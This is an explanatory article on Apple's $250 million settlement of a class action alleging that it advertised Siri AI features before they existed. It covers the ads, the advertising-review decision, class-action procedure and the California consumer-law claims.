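# Apple's $250 million settlement over the delayed AI-powered Siri

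## The delayed Siri and how a US class action works

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle *Landsheft v. Apple*, a lawsuit in which US iPhone buyers accused it of advertising a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, that did not yet exist. Apple denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the buyers' claims. The deal covers about 37 million phones and, if a judge gives it final approval, would be one of the biggest settlements in Apple's history, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

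### What Apple showed in June 2024

Siri has been on the iPhone since 2011, and for most of that time people used it for short commands, such as setting a timer, calling a contact or checking the weather. On 10 June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhone, iPad and Mac, and promised they would make Siri far more useful. Lawyers in the case use the name Enhanced Siri for the Siri features Apple announced that day and later delayed.

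Personal context was the most ambitious part. Apple (2024) said in the press release that Siri would draw on the messages, emails and other information already on a user's phone. Siri would also have onscreen awareness, so that someone who received a friend's new address in a text could ask Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. It would also be able to take hundreds of new actions inside apps, including those from other companies. Apple's example was a request to send Saturday's barbecue photos to a friend.

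MacRumors' *'Siri AI' Lawsuit Update* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user asks Siri about their mother's flight and lunch reservation, and Siri draws the answers from the Mail and Messages apps. The question "When is Mom's flight landing?" contains no airline, flight number or date, so Siri has to work out who Mom is, find the message or email with the flight details, check them against live flight tracking and give an arrival time. The lunch question requires a similar search. A person could do all this by hand in a few minutes, so the appeal was not having to remember which app held what. The feature is also hard to build, because a mistake at any step could send someone to the airport at the wrong time.

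Apple was loose about timing. It said that Apple Intelligence would arrive that fall in beta, an unfinished public version, and that some features would follow "over the course of the next year". The press release did not name those features. A reader could fairly have expected everything by the middle of 2025, and by July 2024 the developer Michael Tsai had titled a blog post "Apple Intelligence for Siri in Spring 2025".

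### The delay and the turn to Google

The iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, and Apple promoted the new Siri in its ads for the phone. On 7 March 2025 Apple announced that the features would be late, and the new target became 2026. Apple then pulled the ads, which had been running for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*.

Why the delay happened is harder to pin down than when. The buyers' lawyers allege that Apple was advertising something it had not built. Apple's own public statement on the settlement gives no cause: it refers only to "the availability of two additional features" and lists the many others it had shipped. (Apple's count of two sits oddly beside the three abilities in its 2024 press release, and the statement does not name them.)

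*Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) links to dated posts about the delay. Within two weeks of the announcement, Apple had moved responsibility for Siri from one executive, John Giannandrea, to another, Mike Rockwell. By February 2026 the plan involved Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and that month there was news of a further delay to the Gemini-powered features. The change of executive and the turn to a competitor suggest, but don't prove, that Apple's own technology wasn't good enough yet. A fuller account probably exists in private. Clarkson, Hart, Thompson and colleagues (2026) wrote in their request for court approval, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, that Apple had given them sworn answers about how and when the features were developed, and that they had interviewed an Apple employee.

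Accounts of Google's role differ slightly. Apple used Gemini models to train the software behind the new assistant, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). PhoneArena more broadly described Apple's AI features as "backed by Google's models". In its June 2026 press release, Apple credited only Apple Foundation Models, which run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. These accounts can all be true, since an Apple model could have been trained using Google's models.

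On an earnings call in April 2026, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said that the personalized Siri would come out that year. Apple presented it on 8 June 2026 under the name Siri AI, as part of iOS 27, the next version of the iPhone's operating system. Developers could try it the same day, and MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) reported that the public test version would come out in July.

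Apple set the general release for 14 September 2026, about 27 months after the first announcement and 18 months after the delay. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 at launch had waited two years. Siri AI still had its beta label at release, as AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) reported. The first major update, iOS 27.2, followed on 26 October and let Siri AI recall earlier conversations, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for iCloud Storage* (2026).

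### What buyers eventually got

Every phone covered by the settlement can run Siri AI. The eligible devices are the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 15 Pro Max and all iPhone 16 models, and Apple (2026) lists all of these as supported, along with later iPhones. Owners who kept their eligible phones therefore did not have to buy a newer one to receive the main features.

Some extras require newer hardware. Apple's most powerful on-device model, which enables more expressive voices and better dictation, runs on the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max but on none of the eligible devices. Apple did not promise these extras in its June 2024 press release, so their absence is not the kind of broken promise the lawsuit is about.

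Language and region also limit access. Siri AI launched in English, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish due in October, according to iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026). It did not launch in China, and it was not available at first on iPhones in the European Union. These regional limits matter little to the case, which concerns US residents who bought their phones in the United States.

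The table sets Apple's two press releases side by side.

| Ability | What Apple promised in June 2024 | What Apple described in June 2026 | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Finding a podcast that a friend recommended, or a parent's flight details, wherever the information sits | Finding a friend's restaurant tip in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email, or photos from a trip | Closely, though Apple did not repeat the example with live flight tracking |
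| Onscreen awareness | Adding an address from a text to a contact card | Answering questions about what is on the screen; suggesting a dish after a text about a potluck, then adding the recipe to Notes | Closely, with more weight on answering questions |
| Actions inside apps | Hundreds of new actions in Apple's and other companies' apps | Drafting an email from scratch; editing and sharing a set of photos | In kind, yes. Apple gave no new count and no example from another company's app |

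In some respects Siri AI goes further than the 2024 plan. It answers general questions with current information from the web, holds back-and-forth conversations and has its own app where users can return to old ones. In 2024 Apple had offered to send questions that Siri could not handle well to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

The table compares two Apple announcements, so it shows what Apple meant to deliver but very little about how reliably it works. Independent evidence is thin and mixed. Engadget's early testing found that Siri AI could answer complex questions. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) reports that in early reviews of the HomeView, Apple's new home display, the assistant failed at some basic tasks. Neither covers a test of the 2024 list on an iPhone 15 Pro or 16, which would settle whether these buyers now have what Apple described. Apple has delivered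 the three abilities late, judging by its announcements. The count of "hundreds" of actions remains unconfirmed.

Late delivery doesn't end the lawsuit, because the buyers' complaint is about what they paid for at the time of purchase. But Clarkson and colleagues listed the timing of the features' eventual release among the risks of continuing the case. Jurors who had Siri AI working on their own phones might be less persuaded by a claim that Apple had sold features that didn't exist.

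### Daily limits and paid upgrades

On a support page from September 2026, Apple said it would in future limit the use of features that depend on its servers, including Siri AI, and charge for more access. Its 2024 announcement had included no such condition and described Apple Intelligence as "free for users". Apple's stated reason was to keep the service reliable for everyone, but Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, described the company as looking to cash in.

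The details came with the second test version of iOS 27.3, on 16 November. According to Gizchina, each device gets a free daily allowance, which resets at midnight local time. Siri AI requests and image tools such as Image Playground count towards it, but simple commands, such as setting a timer or sending a text, do not. Once the allowance is gone, the user can draw on a paid plan from iCloud+, Apple's online storage subscription. The 50GB plan does not raise the daily limit, the 200GB plan, at $2.99 a month, doubles it, and the 12TB plan raises it to as much as 20 times the free amount.

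Apple did not say how large the free allowance was. Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) reported on 28 November that a leaker had put it at 20 tokens per device per day, and that a single request can use more than one token. The latest report, *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026), published on 2 December, described a fall from 320 free requests to 20. Because one report counts tokens and the other counts requests, the practical limit could be lower than 20 questions a day.

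In early December 2026, these figures still came from leaks about test software. Apple has said that the limits will begin with the final release of iOS 27.3, but as of mid-November it had not given a date for that release. Light users may never notice the limits. A heavy user without a large enough storage plan would pay about $36 a year for the cheapest upgrade that helps, more than the settlement's starting payment of $25 per phone.

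In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Apple stated that it "anticipates" delivering further Siri features in future updates "at no additional cost". The planned caps do not plainly contradict that statement, because a basic level of Siri AI costs nothing extra. The statement also appears in the recitals, the background that comes before the terms, and it expresses an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. A buyer would therefore have little success using it as a guarantee of unlimited free access.

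### How a class action works

Suppose a buyer paid tens of dollars too much for an iPhone because of a misleading advertisement. Hiring a lawyer to recover that money would cost many times the amount lost, so almost nobody would sue alone. A class action lets a few people, the named plaintiffs, sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The lawyers usually take their fee from the whole group's recovery, which makes a case over small individual losses worth bringing.

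Peter Landsheft filed the first suit on 19 March 2025, twelve days after Apple announced the delay. Seven similar cases followed, and the federal court in Northern California combined them under Landsheft's name. Sixty-five named plaintiffs now represent the rest of the class.

The people they represent, called the settlement class, are US residents who bought an eligible device in the United States, other than for resale, between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. This class period runs from the day of Apple's announcement to about three weeks after the news of the delay, so the class includes some people who could have known about the delay when they bought. Anyone who fits the description belongs to the class automatically, without signing up, even if they have never heard of the case.

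Because that arrangement binds people to a lawsuit they did not start, a judge must check that it is fair to treat them as a group. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the tests. The group must be too large for its members to join the case one by one, and they must share questions of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of everyone's, and they and their lawyers must represent the others properly. In a case for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than separate suits.

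Judge Noël Wise found that the case met these tests, but only for the purposes of the settlement. Apple maintains that the claims would not have been suitable for a class action if the litigation had continued. If Apple had won that argument, the remaining plaintiffs would have had only individual claims too small to be worth pursuing, which is one reason the question matters so much in settlement talks.

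*Landsheft* settled well before a trial. Apple had asked the judge to dismiss the complaint, and the two sides finished their written arguments on that request on 3 December 2025. Five days later, they reached a settlement in principle at a mediation session, and they then asked the court to postpone its hearings. The judge therefore never decided whether the complaint was good enough to proceed or whether it was true, and no jury heard evidence about what Apple knew or when.

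The two sides in an ordinary dispute can settle by signing an agreement. A class settlement also needs a judge's approval, because it decides the legal rights of millions of people who took no part in the negotiations and whose lawyers' fees depend on the outcome. The court gives that approval in two stages.

On 17 July 2026, Judge Wise granted the settlement preliminary approval in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Wise found that the deal fell within the range of what the court might finally approve and authorized notices to the class. The judge also wrote that the order neither decided the merits of the case nor found Apple liable. Preliminary approval mainly allows class members to learn of the deal and respond to it.

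The settlement depends on final approval. At a hearing, the judge will consider any objections, decide whether the settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate, and rule separately on the lawyers' fees. The July order set that hearing for 29 September 2027 but allowed the court to move it without further notice to the class. Other parts of the timetable have already shifted. The order called for notices to start within 45 days, by the end of August, but the claims website opened only in the second half of September.

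If the judge refuses approval, or the deal fails for another reason, the agreement becomes void. Apple gets its money back, less what the administrator has already spent, and the lawsuit resumes. If the judge approves, class members still have to wait for the effective date, when the settlement can no longer be overturned. An appeal could delay that date considerably. Payments are due within 60 days after the effective date, or as soon as practicable.

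In exchange for the $250 million, class members give Apple a release, a promise not to sue it again over the same facts. The release covers both the claims made in this lawsuit and those that could have been made. It does not affect two separate cases in which Apple shareholders are suing over the same delay.

The release binds even buyers who ignore the notice. They receive no money and lose the right to sue once the settlement takes effect. To receive a payment, a class member has to file a claim by 21 December 2026 (AARP, 2026).

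Class members keep the right to sue Apple only if they opt out by asking in writing to leave the class. Anyone who opts out gets no payment and cannot object to the terms, because the settlement no longer affects them. Each person has to make their own request, since the court will not recognize mass opt-outs. With payments of $25 to $95 per phone, few buyers have much reason to sue Apple on their own. Opting out makes most sense for someone who believes they lost far more than that and is prepared to pay for a lawsuit to prove it.

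## Checking the advertisements against what buyers received

Companies often advertise features before finishing them, which isn't deceptive as long as buyers understand that they will have to wait. The problem is advertising that leaves people believing a feature is ready, or nearly ready, when it isn't. Checking an advertisement means asking what it claims, what an ordinary buyer would take from it, what the small print adds, and what the product could do on the day of sale.

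The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed Apple's advertising in early 2025. The Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) sets out its standards. The Division looks at the overall impression an ad creates and holds the advertiser responsible for every message a consumer could reasonably take from it, even unintended ones. A company needs a reasonable basis for a claim before publishing it. Small print can add detail, but it must be noticeable and close to the claim, and it can't contradict the main message.

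Nobody who bought an eligible phone during the *Landsheft* class period had Enhanced Siri on the day of purchase. The rest of Apple Intelligence also came after the iPhone 16, which reached stores on 20 September 2024.

| Features | When they reached users | Wait after the iPhone 16 went on sale |
|---|---|---|
| First set, including Writing Tools and a redesigned Siri | 28 October 2024 | 5 weeks |
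| Image Playground, Genmoji, Image Wand and ChatGPT in Siri | 11 December 2024 | 12 weeks |
| Priority Notifications | 31 March 2025 | 6 months |
| Personal context, onscreen awareness and the new actions inside apps | 14 September 2026, as part of Siri AI | 2 years |

The redesigned Siri in the first row is easy to confuse with Enhanced Siri. The October 2024 redesign gave Siri a glowing border and let people type their requests. Siri also understood people better when they stumbled over their words, but it still couldn't search their messages for flight details.

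### The June 2024 keynote

Apple introduced the features at its annual developers' conference, in a presentation that switched between the future and present tenses. Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) quotes it at length. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said "We are designing Apple Intelligence to be able to orchestrate" hundreds of actions, which sounds like work in progress. He then said it "can process the relevant personal data" to work out whether a late meeting would make him miss his daughter's play. Kelsey Peterson, Apple's director of machine learning and AI, began the airport example by saying Siri "is going to be able to help me". After asking the question, Peterson described the answer as something Siri "actually" does.

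Federighi explained the timing about 19 minutes after the airport example, and he was no more specific than the press release about which features would come later.

Apple mixed its tenses in the press release too. It wrote in the main text that Siri "will be able to" take hundreds of new actions, but in a picture caption that Siri "can now" take them. It gave the timing in the last paragraph.

Journalists differed on when the new Siri features would arrive. CRN's *'Apple Intelligence' Revealed* listed a new era for Siri among 12 features coming "this fall". Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal was more careful and told viewers that Siri would "eventually" understand what was on the screen. The buyers' lawyers argue that Apple encouraged people to expect the features that fall, because it usually announces features in June and releases them with the new iPhone in the fall. The Division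 described the same pattern.

Hardly anyone watching the June keynote would have thought the features were ready that day. If it misled people, it was about how soon the features would come and how sure Apple could be of finishing them.

### The commercial with Bella Ramsey

The September commercial was much more direct. Bella Ramsey, an actor known for *The Last of Us*, sees an acquaintance coming and can't remember his name. Ramsey asks Siri for the name of the person they met at a certain café a couple of months earlier. Siri supplies it, Zac Wingate, in time for Ramsey to greet him as if they had remembered. The words "More personal Siri" appear on screen, and the ad closes with "Hello, Apple Intelligence" and "iPhone 16 Pro".

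The small print at the bottom of the picture was in what the lawyers describe as a faint font. It began "Apple Intelligence coming fall 2024" and added a condition about language settings. The next sentence was "Some features and languages will be coming over the next year."

A viewer who caught all of that would still not know that the one ability shown in the ad was among the features coming later. Viewers would naturally assume the phone could do it at launch or very soon after, because companies normally build launch commercials around such features. Clarkson Law Firm makes this argument and also claims that the small print promised Siri itself by the fall because it contained the words "with Siri". The second argument is weaker because, in context, those words are part of the language condition.

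Apple used the future tense in its description of the video, writing that Siri "will be able to assist you like never before", according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls iPhone 16 Ad Showing Off 'More Personal Siri'*. That helps Apple a little, but someone who saw the ad during a football game would not have seen the description.

The lawyers allege that Apple showed the commercial during baseball playoffs and NFL games, on social media and in cinemas, and that it drew hundreds of millions of impressions on television alone. They also say it ran for at least seven months, but that can't be right, because it first appeared in September 2024 and came down in early March 2025. On 2 March, five days before Apple announced the delay, the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman posted that the ad was five months old and that Apple's AI "still cannot do what is shown here".

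### "Available now"

Apple's iPhone 16 web page initially promoted Apple Intelligence with the words "coming this fall" in smaller type. Its Siri section showed a phone answering the question about the mother's flight. Below that, Apple wrote in the present tense that awareness of personal context "enables Siri to help you in ways that are unique to you".

At some point Apple began using a stronger phrase, "Apple Intelligence. Available Now." Clarkson Law Firm dates the change to around 20 September 2024, when Apple had not yet released any of the features. But the firm also quotes a customer on Apple's support forum who, apparently in late October, complained about the television ads while conceding that Apple's website did not yet call the features available. If the firm's date is right, the phrase was false of every feature for five weeks, whereas if Apple waited until 28 October, it was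 false of only some.

The phrase "Available Now" stood at the top of Apple's page about Apple Intelligence, above descriptions of features that included Siri's onscreen awareness, personal context and actions across apps. Footnote markers beside the descriptions led to a small note at the bottom of the page: "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." A longer note, attached to the "Available Now" claim, listed the supported devices and languages. It also included the line "additional features and languages will be available in April", so Apple must have written that version in early 2025.

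Neither note identified the missing features. A careful shopper could have worked out what they were from Apple's support pages and press releases, but the claims did not link to either.

### What the National Advertising Division decided

The National Advertising Division opened its inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. Companies follow its recommendations voluntarily. Apple supplied product demonstrations, support pages and press releases. The decision mentions no consumer survey. When the Division has no reliable evidence of how people understood an ad, it judges for itself what a consumer would take from it.

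It closed the case on 10 April 2025 with separate outcomes for three groups of claims.

- For Priority Notifications, the image tools and the ChatGPT connection, the Division found that Apple had no support for its availability claims when it first made them. The footnotes were neither prominent nor close enough, and they contradicted the broad claim at the top. All these features had arrived by the time of the decision, so the Division recommended that Apple avoid suggesting in future that features are available when they are not.
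- For the new Siri abilities, it found that the page reasonably conveyed that they were available as part of the iPhone 16 launch, "which it was not". During the inquiry Apple told the Division that the features would miss their planned date. It then added a bold notice under each Siri claim stating that the feature "is in development" and would come in a future update. The Division reviewed the revised page and found it adequate.
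- It did not judge the Ramsey commercial at all. Apple said during the inquiry that it would permanently stop using the ad's claims. For compliance purposes, the Division treated them as if it had recommended that step.

The reasoning about footnotes came from an earlier case about AT&T's fiber internet service. Kelley Drye's *Multiple Bites at the Apple over AI Claims* explains that when an advertiser offers something with limited availability, it must state the limit in the main claim, not just in a footnote. Apple could have met that standard with a headline such as "First features available now".

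Apple replied that it disagreed with the findings "related to features that are available to users now" but would follow the recommendations. That objection covers the image tools and notifications but does not mention the Siri finding.

Both sides of the later debate have overstated what the decision shows. Clarkson Law Firm wrote that the Division "would later note" that viewers would take the commercial as an accurate picture of what Siri could currently do. That wording comes from the Division's list of claims to examine, and the Division never ruled on that claim. Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's advice to advertisers, states that Apple took the video down as a result of the Division's recommendations, but Apple had withdrawn it before the Division made any. The decision also contains no finding about what Apple knew or intended. It is good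 evidence that the web page gave a false impression, but it does not establish whether the commercial or the keynote did.

### Apple's case that it disclosed a gradual rollout

Apple moved to dismiss the lawsuit in September 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025) quotes its central argument, that Apple had been clear "from the outset" that features "would be delivered over time and continue to evolve". By then Apple had delivered more than 20 Apple Intelligence features, and the buyers were complaining about the timing of two. Apple added that the buyers had also received better cameras, faster chips and improved displays. According to iDrop News' *Apple Pushes Back Against 'Baseless' Siri Lawsuit*, Apple also pointed out that the buyers did not call their phones defective, were still using them, and would get the remaining Siri features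 free.

The document that most supports Apple's case is a press release from 9 September 2024, the day Apple unveiled the iPhone 16 and four days before pre-orders opened. Apple (2024) first described the features due in October, including the redesigned Siri. Under the heading "Many More Features to Come", it then listed personal context, onscreen awareness and the new actions inside apps, which would arrive "later this year and in the months following". Anyone who read this before ordering knew that the main Siri abilities would not be in the first release and might not come until 2025.

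This is a real disclosure, and the buyers' lawyers give it too little weight in the complaint. They concentrate on a different release from the same day, about the iPhone 16 itself, which they say scheduled the Siri abilities for later in 2024. They quote Apple's statement in that release that, with the first set of features, Siri "becomes more natural, contextually relevant, and personal". Apple had used almost the same words in June to introduce the whole Siri upgrade, including personal context, so a reader could easily have concluded that the personal Siri from the commercial was coming in October.

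Apple's count of features is less persuasive than its disclosures, because it counts an emoji generator the same as a new assistant. The lawyers cite a Morgan Stanley survey from November 2024 in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. Apple did deliver a good many tools for buyers who wanted AI in general, but anyone who upgraded for the assistant got very little of what they had paid for.

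In the small print of its September 2024 commercial, Apple promised the features "over the next year". Read generously, that gave it until September 2025, so it had not yet broken the promise when it announced the delay in March 2025. It went on to miss the deadline by about a year.

The state of the software in 2024 is important because it bears on whether Apple had good reason to expect the features within a year. If Apple did, its small print was an honest forecast that later proved wrong. If it didn't, the small print was misleading too.

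### Whether the demonstration was working software

Federighi gave Apple's explanation in a June 2025 interview with the technology site Tom's Guide. As Clarkson Law Firm paraphrases it, he said that Apple had shown a first version of the underlying software, V1, at the 2024 conference and had been confident of releasing the features in December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Apple then decided that V1 would never work well enough for customers and moved to a second design, V2. Federighi said that Apple told the public as soon as it realized it needed V2. Asked why the company had promoted the features so early, he answered that the world wanted a complete picture of Apple's thinking on AI.

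In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, a senior director on the Siri team, told staff at a meeting that the delay was especially "ugly" because Apple had already shown the features in public. Bloomberg also reported that executives had worried because the features didn't work properly in their own tests, and that some people in the AI division thought Apple might have to scrap the features. According to a later report, engineers blamed marketing for overhyping the features, while marketing said it had followed the engineers' timelines.

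The buyers' lawyers call the features "vaporware", meaning products a company has announced but not built. Michael Gartenberg, a former Apple marketer, called Apple Intelligence the clearest example ever of "over-promising and under-delivering". Neither remark is evidence of whether the software in the demonstration ran. The lawyers' main answer to Federighi is that the admission came after the months when most people buy a new iPhone.

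The two sides may disagree less on that point than it seems. The complaint repeatedly states that Enhanced Siri "did not exist", but it also refers to an early prototype that was reportedly barely functional, and to the lack of a "reliable working version". Federighi's account likewise implies that Apple had software it could show but not ship. The two sides dispute how bad V1 was and when Apple's managers knew it. According to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple has argued in a separate shareholder case that there is no proof it knew in June 2024 that the work would take longer than expected. The internal records might settle the matter. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* states that the buyers' lawyers reviewed tens of thousands of pages of technical files, marketing files and internal messages, but most of that material is not public.

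If Federighi's dates are right and Apple expected the features in December 2024 at the earliest, it knew in September that nobody buying the phone at launch could do what Ramsey did in the commercial. Apple could therefore have written "this feature is coming later" on the screen, but it chose "some features" instead. The dates don't show that Apple expected to miss its deadline.

### Three buyers

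The advertisements changed over the class period, so the strength of a buyer's complaint depends a good deal on the date of purchase.

Devon Simmons of Utah, one of the named plaintiffs, bought an iPhone 15 Pro Max on 5 July 2024 for about $1,285, after reading news coverage of the keynote. Apple had not yet released the Ramsey commercial or the "available now" banner. It had named the phone as a supported model and had said that none of the new features would arrive before the fall. A buyer like Simmons was not misled about what the phone could do that day, so such a buyer's complaint depends almost entirely on whether Apple had good grounds for its June forecast, which is the hardest thing to prove from outside the company. The Division's decision is little help here because it concentrated on the iPhone 16 launch.

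Nyrek Mason of Virginia bought an iPhone 16 on 25 September 2024 for about $847 and remembers Apple's ads on television, YouTube and billboards. The phone had no Apple Intelligence features until late October. This is the strongest of the three cases, because the commercial showed a finished feature and its small print did not disclose that the feature was missing. Apple's best answer is its 9 September press release, which had already set out the order in which the features would arrive. Under the Division's standards, a press release on another page would not make up for the omission in the ad, but a buyer who had read the release would have a much weaker complaint.

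Someone could have bought an iPhone 16e, the cheapest eligible device at $599, on 20 March 2025, about two weeks after Apple announced the delay. By then the commercial was gone from Apple's YouTube channel. Apple had also added "in development" notices to its web page in the middle of the month, according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025). But "available now" stayed at the top of that page until 31 March, two days after the class period ended, so this buyer could have seen it alongside the new notices.

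The warning was specific, bold and directly under each Siri claim, and the Division later judged that kind of notice to be enough. Someone who bought the phone in a store in late March could still have expected the new Siri if they had watched the ads all winter, missed the news and not visited Apple's website, but that is a weak basis for blaming Apple's advertising. Someone who bought it on 8 March would have a better case, since the notices were not yet up.

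## Building the legal case and answering it

To recover money over a misleading advertisement, a buyer must show that it broke a particular law, influenced the purchase and caused a loss. In *Landsheft* the buyers' lawyers relied mainly on three California consumer laws, which were written long before AI assistants but cover false claims about any product. In the complaint, Clarkson Law Firm cites an advisory in which California's attorney general warned companies that existing law applies to claims about what AI products can do and when people can get them.

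### Three California laws

The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists forbidden sales practices, and the lawyers accused Apple of three: claiming that a product has features it lacks, claiming that it is of a higher standard than it is, and advertising it with no intention of selling it as advertised. Buyers who win can recover damages, including punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. Before seeking damages, buyers must give the company 30 days' notice, and three of the California plaintiffs sent Apple demand letters in March and April 2025.

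The False Advertising Law bars a company from publishing a statement that it knows, or with reasonable care would know, is untrue or misleading.

The Unfair Competition Law is the broadest of the three and prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so violating either of the other two statutes also violates this one. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant it to. Courts disagree about what counts as unfair. Some weigh the usefulness of the conduct against the harm, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy the legislature has declared or damages competition. Clarkson Law Firm argues that advertising a feature that didn't exist had no legitimate use. That goes too far for the June 2024 keynote, since app developers benefit from hearing about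 new features early, but it is more convincing for a television commercial aimed at people about to buy a phone.

Buyers can win under all three laws without proving that Apple lied, so the dispute over how well the first version of the software worked and what Apple's managers knew about it matters less to these claims. If the September commercial gave people a false idea of what the phone could do, Apple's sincere belief that the features would arrive within months is not a complete defense. That belief would matter much more to the separate claim of ordinary fraud, where buyers must prove that Apple knew its statements were false or didn't care whether they were true. It would also matter to punitive damages.

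Courts judge advertisements by their likely effect on a "reasonable consumer". The buyers must show that Apple's advertisements would probably have misled a significant share of their intended audience, acting sensibly. One confused customer is not enough, but a reasonable consumer need not study the footnotes. The National Advertising Division used a similar approach when it reviewed Apple's web page, though its findings do not bind a court.

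A claim is material if a reasonable buyer would think it important in deciding whether to buy. Reliance requires that the claim played a substantial part in the decision of the person suing, though it need not have been the only reason. A false claim about a phone's main new feature could easily be material, but a buyer who never saw the claim did not rely on it.

Nobody could question tens of millions of buyers about what they had seen, so California courts can infer that a whole class relied on a material misstatement if the company made the same one to all its members. The named plaintiffs still have to show their own reliance, which gave Apple an obvious point to challenge.

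### From one buyer to 69

Peter Landsheft bought an iPhone 16 Pro Max through a phone carrier for about $1,153 in October 2024 and sued Apple on 19 March 2025. Some reports date the lawsuit to 2024, but Apple had not announced the delay by then. Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025), published the day after the filing, described a complaint focused on the Bella Ramsey commercial. Landsheft's lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, objected that Apple had withdrawn the ad without retracting similar claims elsewhere. Axios noted that the firm, which had already sued Google and OpenAI over their AI practices, was now suing over AI features that had not shipped.

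Other buyers soon filed their own cases, and their lawyers used different names for what was missing. Varbanovski's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 April, called it "Conversational Siri". Martin and Butler's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) called the Siri makeover the centerpiece of Apple Intelligence. The complaint in *Accardi v. Apple*, filed on 15 May, alleged that the new Siri was "a primary reason" to buy an iPhone 16, according to Daily Journal's *Hey Siri, AI features delay brings putative class action* (2025). Seven cases joined Landsheft's, some of which had started in other courts. On 22 May the court put three law firms in charge: Clarkson, Kaplan Fox & Kilsheimer, and Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy.

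The firms filed a single consolidated complaint on 21 July 2025. It ran to more than 200 pages, with 69 named plaintiffs and 54 legal claims, most of which repeat the same accusation under different states' laws. The lawyers amended the complaint in 2026 and say they added no new kind of claim. In that version, they bring ten claims for buyers nationwide, or for smaller groups if the court rejects a national class, and the rest state by state.

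To make the state claims possible, Clarkson and colleagues sought plaintiffs from a broad range of states. They wrote in their request for court approval that they had vetted hundreds of potential plaintiffs. The 69 they chose came from 38 states.

The July 2025 complaint covered only iPhone 16 models bought on or after 13 September 2024, when pre-orders opened. On 1 May 2026, four days before the date of the settlement agreement, the lawyers filed an amended complaint that added the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max and moved the starting date back to 10 June 2024. Apple's motion to dismiss therefore never addressed early buyers like Devon Simmons, who joined the case only after the two sides had agreed to settle.

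### Apple asks which advertisement each buyer saw

Apple filed its 35-page motion to dismiss on 25 September 2025. The motion included the argument about a gradual rollout, but Apple mainly challenged the complaint on reliance.

Federal courts require more detail in fraud cases than in most others. Under Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, plaintiffs must identify the false statement, who made it, and when and where. Judges also apply the rule to consumer claims based on deception. According to iClarified's *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss Class-Action Lawsuit Over Apple Intelligence Delays* (2025), Apple objected that most of the plaintiffs referred only to "generic 'advertisements' or 'representations'". Apple argued that others identified particular ads but did not state that they had seen them before buying, which matters because an ad first seen after a purchase can't have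 influenced it.

The buyers' lawyers filed their opposition on 6 November. To show reliance, they mostly use short accounts of each plaintiff's purchase, and the accounts in the amended complaint vary considerably in strength.

- Shaun Carroll of Alabama ordered an iPhone 16 Pro Max on 19 September 2024 for about $1,400. Carroll remembers the Ramsey commercial and relied on its picture of a working assistant. This is close to what Apple said was missing, since it names an ad and puts it before the purchase.
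- Tyshaun Butler of California pre-ordered two phones on 13 September 2024 for about $2,434 and recalls Apple's marketing emails, social media ads and store displays. The account identifies types of advertising, but no particular message.
- Lauren Norman of California bought an iPhone 16 Plus in February 2025 and recalls only Apple ads promoting Apple Intelligence and the new Siri. Apple's word "generic" seems fair here.
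- Gary Rasmussen of Alaska had read technical articles and blog posts about the promised features, as well as seeing Apple's ads. Apple could argue that it isn't responsible for what bloggers wrote. (The complaint dates this purchase to October 2025, months after the first consolidated complaint, which is presumably a slip for 2024.)

Much of the surrounding text is identical from one plaintiff to the next. Nearly all of them say, in the same words, that they wanted to be among the first owners of a phone with an AI personal assistant. Such repetition is common in large class actions, but it raises the suspicion that the lawyers supplied the memories. Most accounts also say the plaintiffs saw the advertisements "prior to the date of purchase", which is the point Apple had raised. The lawyers had read Apple's motion before they filed this version, so the July wording may have been weaker.

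The word "pervasive" appears throughout, probably for a legal reason. In *In re Tobacco II Cases*, a 2009 decision about cigarette advertising, the California Supreme Court held that people exposed to a long advertising campaign do not have to identify the particular ads they relied on. Few people can remember which of many similar commercials persuaded them. But the tobacco companies had advertised for decades, while Apple promoted Enhanced Siri for about nine months. Apple could reasonably have argued that the exception did not cover a buyer in September 2024, who had seen perhaps a week of television ads.

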